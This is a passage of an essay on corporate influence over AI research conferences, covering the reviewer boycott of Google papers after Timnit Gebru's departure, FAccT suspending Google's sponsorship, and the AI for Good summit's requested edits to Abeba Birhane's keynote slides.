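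Peer review also comes too late to control most of this information, because AI researchers often put their papers online before submitting them. Rejecting a paper that is already online affects the researchers' careers more than what an attacker can read. Strict rules could therefore discourage people who study dangers openly while doing little to stop anyone who wants to exploit them. The very small number of rejections on ethical grounds suggests that conferences have so far avoided this, but it doesn't rule out that they also accepted papers they should have rejected.

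### Sponsors and organisers

The dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google spread to conferences almost immediately. In December 2020, as NeurIPS was starting, some researchers announced that they would not review Google's papers until the company changed its position. According to VentureBeat, Google was then the world's largest contributor to AI research conferences. A large boycott could therefore have caused real difficulties.

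The boycott was hard to carry out because NeurIPS and similar conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so someone who wanted to refuse Google papers often would not know which ones they were. If it had succeeded, it would also have hurt researchers who had no say in Gebru's dismissal, including the remaining members of her team. The boycott's main effect was probably to show how angry people were.

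The dispute also drew attention to the number of organisers who worked for Google. Hugo Larochelle, the general chair of NeurIPS that year, led Google Brain's Montreal laboratory. He praised Gebru's earlier work and her role in founding Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers, but didn't answer VentureBeat's question about corporate influence on academic research. Nothing suggests that Larochelle interfered with any paper, but employees have reasons to say little during a public dispute involving their employer, which is a good argument against having organisers who might need to criticise theirs.

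FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021, shortly before that year's conference and less than two weeks after Google had fired Margaret Mitchell, but Google's researchers could still present their papers. Michael Ekstrand, one of the people responsible for sponsorship, said the executive committee thought having Google as a sponsor would not be in the community's best interests. The organisers also promised to revise their sponsorship policy.

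Gebru had helped to found FAccT, so its organisers were hardly neutral in the dispute. They were also protecting the conference's reputation, since it was about to host *Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that Google had tried to stop. The suspension shows that an AI ethics conference could give up money from one of the field's richest companies. It doesn't show that sponsors had influenced the programme before then, and FAccT's acceptance of *Stochastic Parrots* suggests that sponsorship had done little to protect Google from criticism.

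In July 2025, Birhane was due to give a keynote at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, organises with support from technology companies. By her account, hours before she went on stage, the organisers asked her to remove references to Palestine and Israel from her slides and to replace "genocide" with "war crimes". They also objected to a slide about Meta's alleged use of pirated material to train its models. She understood that she could not speak unless she agreed. She gave an edited version and afterwards published her original slides.

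The agency told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views on the role of technology in society. It didn't address the changes Birhane had described, so its reply doesn't contradict her account. Readers can see what she removed by comparing her two sets of slides.

The organisers' motives are less clear. The agency answers to nearly every government, so it would have diplomatic reasons to avoid accusing a member of genocide, whoever paid for the summit. Diplomacy is a weaker explanation for the objection to the Meta slide. The organisers may have worried about offending companies that support the event, or about repeating a legal allegation from their own stage, but we can't tell which from Birhane's account. AI for Good is a public summit, not a research conference, so she was not presenting a paper that reviewers had approved. She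 could publish her criticism elsewhere the same day, but the officials and executives in the hall heard the version the organisers had accepted.
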